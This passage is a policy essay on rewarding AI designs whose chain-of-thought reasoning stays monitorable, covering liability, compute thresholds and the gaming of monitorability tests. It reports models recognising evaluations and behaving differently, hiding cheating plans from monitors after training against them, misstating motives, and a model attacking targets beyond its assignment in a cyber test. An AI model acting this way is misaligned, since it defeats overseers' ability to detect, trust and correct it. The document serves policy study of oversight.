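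Lighter duties are easier to reverse than a higher threshold. A regulator could require outside evaluations every two years instead of every year, and return to yearly evaluations if the model became harder to monitor. A higher threshold would be a bigger reward, because it could exempt a model from the strictest duties. Nobody seems to have proposed a higher threshold for legible designs, although Pistillo and Villalobos would set separate, lower thresholds for distilled and expanded models.

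Governments could also favour such designs when they buy software. From 1983 the US Defense Department graded the security of computer systems, and its top grade required formal verification of the design. Digital Equipment Corporation built a system for that grade but cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few customers. A preference in government purchasing is therefore unlikely to change a product built for a much larger private market.

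Liability rules can make opaque designs riskier to sell. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it was likely. Member states have until December 2026 to apply these rules. The directive doesn't mention chains of thought, but a company with a readable record of what its model did could find it easier to defend itself. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

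| Instrument | Benefit to the developer | Closest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Protection from some lawsuits or penalties | SB 813 and Ball's proposal, for certified developers | A poor certifier can leave victims without compensation |
| Lighter duties | Fewer evaluations or reports | The EU code, for models similar to one already assessed | A small reward may change little |
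| Higher threshold | No strict duties until a larger training run | Pistillo and Villalobos's lower thresholds for other designs | The developer can pass the test only after training |
| Procurement preference | Government contracts | US grades for secure computer systems | Private customers may matter more |
| Liability rules | A stronger defence in court | EU Product Liability Directive | They apply only after somebody suffers harm |

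Most proposals specifically about readable reasoning rely on disclosure and cooperation. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo discuss voluntary agreements, domestic policy, international agreements and ways to verify compliance. They recommend that governments prepare for verification now, before they know how costly it will be to keep models monitorable. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard.

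### The case for a reward

The argument for rewarding legible designs has five premises:

1. A legible model poses less risk than an equally able model that nobody can read.
2. A regulator can measure legibility.
3. The measure keeps working after a reward depends on it.
4. Developers respond to the reward.
5. The rule doesn't lock in today's technology.

Astra seems to contradict the first premise, because it is less monitorable than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but apparently behaved better. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the simulation as a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. The researchers knew about this problem only because they could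 read the reasoning.

Readable reasoning also helps evaluators distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. In a simulated cybersecurity test by AISI, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. In the runs most likely to provoke this, Astra always considered the limits of the assignment in its chain of thought, but often went ahead. Without the chain of thought, evaluators might have thought it had misunderstood the task.

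Legibility reduces risk only if somebody reads the model's reasoning and can intervene. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one to carry out an attack, has no reason to monitor it. The first premise is therefore strongest for models that a company runs and monitors itself. A law could reward legible designs only if they are actively monitored, which would exclude most downloadable models.

### Whether a regulator could trust the test

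Existing tests can measure monitorability, but the score depends on the tasks, the monitor and how much the model writes, and it is subject to sampling error. In the example with a score of 0.72, 1,000 tasks give a 95% margin of about plus or minus 0.04, which is too wide to show reliably whether the model met a pass mark of 0.7. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

The regulator could itself choose the tasks and the monitor, but it would need access to the full chain of thought. Developers may resist this because other companies can use readable reasoning to distil their models, as Kahn notes. Confidential access would address most of that concern, because the regulator could read the reasoning without making it public.

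The premise about rewards is harder to defend. Suppose a developer penalises its model during training whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving honestly or by cheating without writing down the plan. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* cites OpenAI research suggesting that using a monitor's verdict as a reward in this way makes the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring.

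The Frontier Model Forum's advice to avoid training reasoning to "look nice" is sensible but may not be enough. According to a 2025 OpenAI paper summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 50 AI action plan responses*, more capable models may still learn to hide cheating when developers train only their outputs.

If a legal test rewarded reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, a developer could train a model to produce such reasoning on tasks like those in the test. The model's score would rise even if its reasoning concealed misbehaviour everywhere else. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

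Keeping the tasks secret and changing them often would make this harder. A regulator could also ask developers to disclose any training that used the chain of thought. But a model that recognises tests, as Astra sometimes seems to, could still behave differently during them.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful approach. They rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour. They measure this with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning. For example, suppose a reader first thinks an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes one outcome 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

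The method improved monitorability in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. This is good evidence that developers can restore some of the lost monitorability without training against the monitor. But a model's reasoning can predict its answer well and still misstate its motive, as Astra's did on the health questions. The method also needs testing on the largest models, where unreadable reasoning would matter most.

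### Whether developers would respond

Delaney and colleagues use "monitorability tax" to mean what a developer gives up by keeping its model monitorable, relative to the benefit to society. Competition can push every company towards unreadable designs, even if they would all prefer readable ones.

At Heim and Koessler's price, training an ordinary model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million. If a looped model reaches the same ability with half the training compute, its developer saves $14 million. A rule that rewarded the ordinary design by sparing its developer a hypothetical $2 million in compliance costs would offset only a seventh of that saving. The reward would make the ordinary model cheaper only if the looped design saved less than about 7% of the training cost. For a popular model, the savings on inference could be much larger, which would make the reward even less important.

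A modest reward could still influence smaller choices, such as whether to shorten the chain of thought to make a product slightly faster. Developers also have reasons to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning to find problems and calls preserving this ability a core goal of its research. But for a design that cuts costs by half, a minimum requirement would probably be more effective than a reward.

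### Design standards and performance standards

A law that rewarded written chains of thought would set a design standard, which prescribes how to build something. Rewarding any system whose misbehaviour outsiders could reliably detect would instead set a performance standard, which prescribes the result.

American pollution rules show the risk of prescribing a design. The Clean Air Act of 1977 in effect required new coal power stations to use scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), Popp found that inventions under this rule cut the cost of running scrubbers but didn't make them remove more pollution. After 1990, power stations could trade permits and choose how to reduce emissions, and new inventions began to make scrubbers remove more pollution too.

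Performance standards fail when nobody can check in time whether a design meets them. New Zealand relaxed its detailed building rules in the early 1990s, allowing any construction method that met general requirements such as keeping water out. Inspectors couldn't reliably judge whether a house would meet these requirements when they approved it, and thousands of homes later leaked and rotted.

Aviation uses both kinds of standard. Regulators limit how often critical functions may fail, and the DO-178 standard prescribes how developers must document and check software. Levy and Perl report that no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure in software certified under it. However, checking software against a specification can't correct a dangerous specification. Flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people by responding, as designed, to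 false sensor readings.

A performance-based rule for AI would be closer to technological neutrality. Meyers and colleagues accept that regulation may favour one design over another when a higher goal, such as accountability, clearly justifies it. Readable reasoning serves that goal, but a better method may replace it. OpenAI says that future monitoring could use a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. Such methods are still immature. Google DeepMind researchers, cited by Henry, found that most struggle with large models and long chains of thought.

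A regulator could therefore reward reliable detection by any method and treat readable chains of thought as one way to achieve it. This would allow new designs, but it would rely more heavily on a test that developers have strong reasons to game.

### A rule with two thresholds

Suppose the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, but only for models that pass a monitorability test. Of three hypothetical models with equal ability, the higher threshold would apply only to the ordinary, readable one, because the two looped models fail the test.

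| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Covered with one threshold of 10^25? | Covered with two thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Looped, saving 50% | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Looped, saving 90% | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |

A single threshold already favours the third model, which is exempt because its design needs less compute. Adding the higher threshold also exempts the readable model, but it can't make the third model subject to the rules.

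The general effect depends on how much compute the looped design saves. If it saves a share s, it crosses its threshold at the level of ability that a readable model reaches with this much compute:

10^25 / (1 − s)

With a saving of 50%, that is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so looped models face the strict duties at a much lower level of ability than readable ones. With a saving of 90%, it is 10^26, and the two designs are treated equally. A tenfold gap between the thresholds therefore favours readable models whenever the saving is below 90%. These figures assume that the savings Kahn reports also apply to training, which may not be true.

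Providers would also need to count each pass through looped parameters. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D assumes that each token passes through each parameter once. If half of a model's parameters process each token four times and the rest process it once, the correct total is about 2.5 times what the formula gives.

The rule could exempt many models. The median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that about 84 models will lie between the two thresholds at the end of 2028. If half of those passed the test, 42 models would avoid the presumption of systemic risk. Some of them could still help with a cyberattack, because passing the test wouldn't make a model less capable.

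Timing is another problem, because nobody can test a model's chain of thought until training has produced one. The lower threshold would have to apply during training, and the model could be exempted only after it passed the test. Further training could make the chain of thought harder to monitor, so the provider would have to repeat the test after major updates.

Astra's results suggest that the same model might pass with long reasoning but fail with short reasoning. The law would have to require a model to pass at every setting customers can use. Otherwise a provider could qualify with a slow, readable setting and mostly sell a fast one that leaves little reasoning for a monitor to read.

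A safer version would keep 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for notification, security and capability tests for all designs. A model that passed the monitorability test could undergo outside evaluations less often, as long as its provider kept the monitor running and preserved the records. The reward would be smaller and would probably influence fewer developers. But if a model passed by mistake, the regulator would still know that it existed and what it could do.
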